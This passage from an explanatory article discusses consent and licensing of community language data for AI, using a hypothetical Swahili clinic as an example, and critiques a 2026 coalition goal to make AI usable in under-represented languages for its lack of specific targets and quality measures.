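Collecting more local data can be unfair to the people who provide it. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the data-sharing platform Mozilla Data Collective, told Pollard that the "original sin" of many AI tools was training on text scraped from the internet. The platform lets communities share language data on their own terms. According to *Africa's AI challenge* (Barker, 2026), Togo's government has asked citizens directly for texts, recordings and translations for models that cover the country's languages.

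Consent and open access can conflict. If a community publishes recordings under an open licence, local developers can use them for free, but so can the largest AI companies. The community generally can't withdraw that permission later or charge for it. A restricted licence would let the community keep control, but could shut out the small local teams that most need the data.

The clinic would face this choice with its own messages. They would help improve Swahili medical AI, but a patient who writes about a miscarriage has agreed only to treatment. The clinic would need separate permission to publish the messages, and removing names might not protect someone in a small village.

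### The September 2026 commitment

In September 2026, 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI's foundation, set a shared goal that within five years, an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages should be able to use AI "in their own language and voice". The full statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, promises work on open data, tests of progress, practical tools and safe use, and calls for consent and local ownership.

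The statement commits the signatories to very little. It doesn't specify which languages they will cover, how accurate the tools must be, how much each organisation will spend or what happens if they miss the goal. According to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), the coalition's structure and governance will be worked out over the coming year. Pollard reports that a secretariat will track each signatory's commitments and that the foundation may "nudge" partners to fill gaps. The foundation has separately committed $1 billion to AI projects in health, education and farming, but that money isn't set aside for language data.

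A goal that counts people also favours large languages. Making AI usable in Urdu would count as much as making it usable in 246 languages with a million speakers each. Starting with large languages may be sensible, but the coalition could get close to its target without improving AI in thousands of small ones.

The wording also leaves room for poor quality. It sets a minimum standard, that AI should work "well enough" for people to do what matters to them, but gives no number. A Swahili speaker who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot is already "able to use" AI in one sense. CODI (2026), a coalition that signed the commitment, is asking the other signatories to test their systems on low-resource languages. Outsiders could judge whether the goal had been met if signatories published those results for each language and each important use, including results for the cheaper models that clinics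 and schools can afford.
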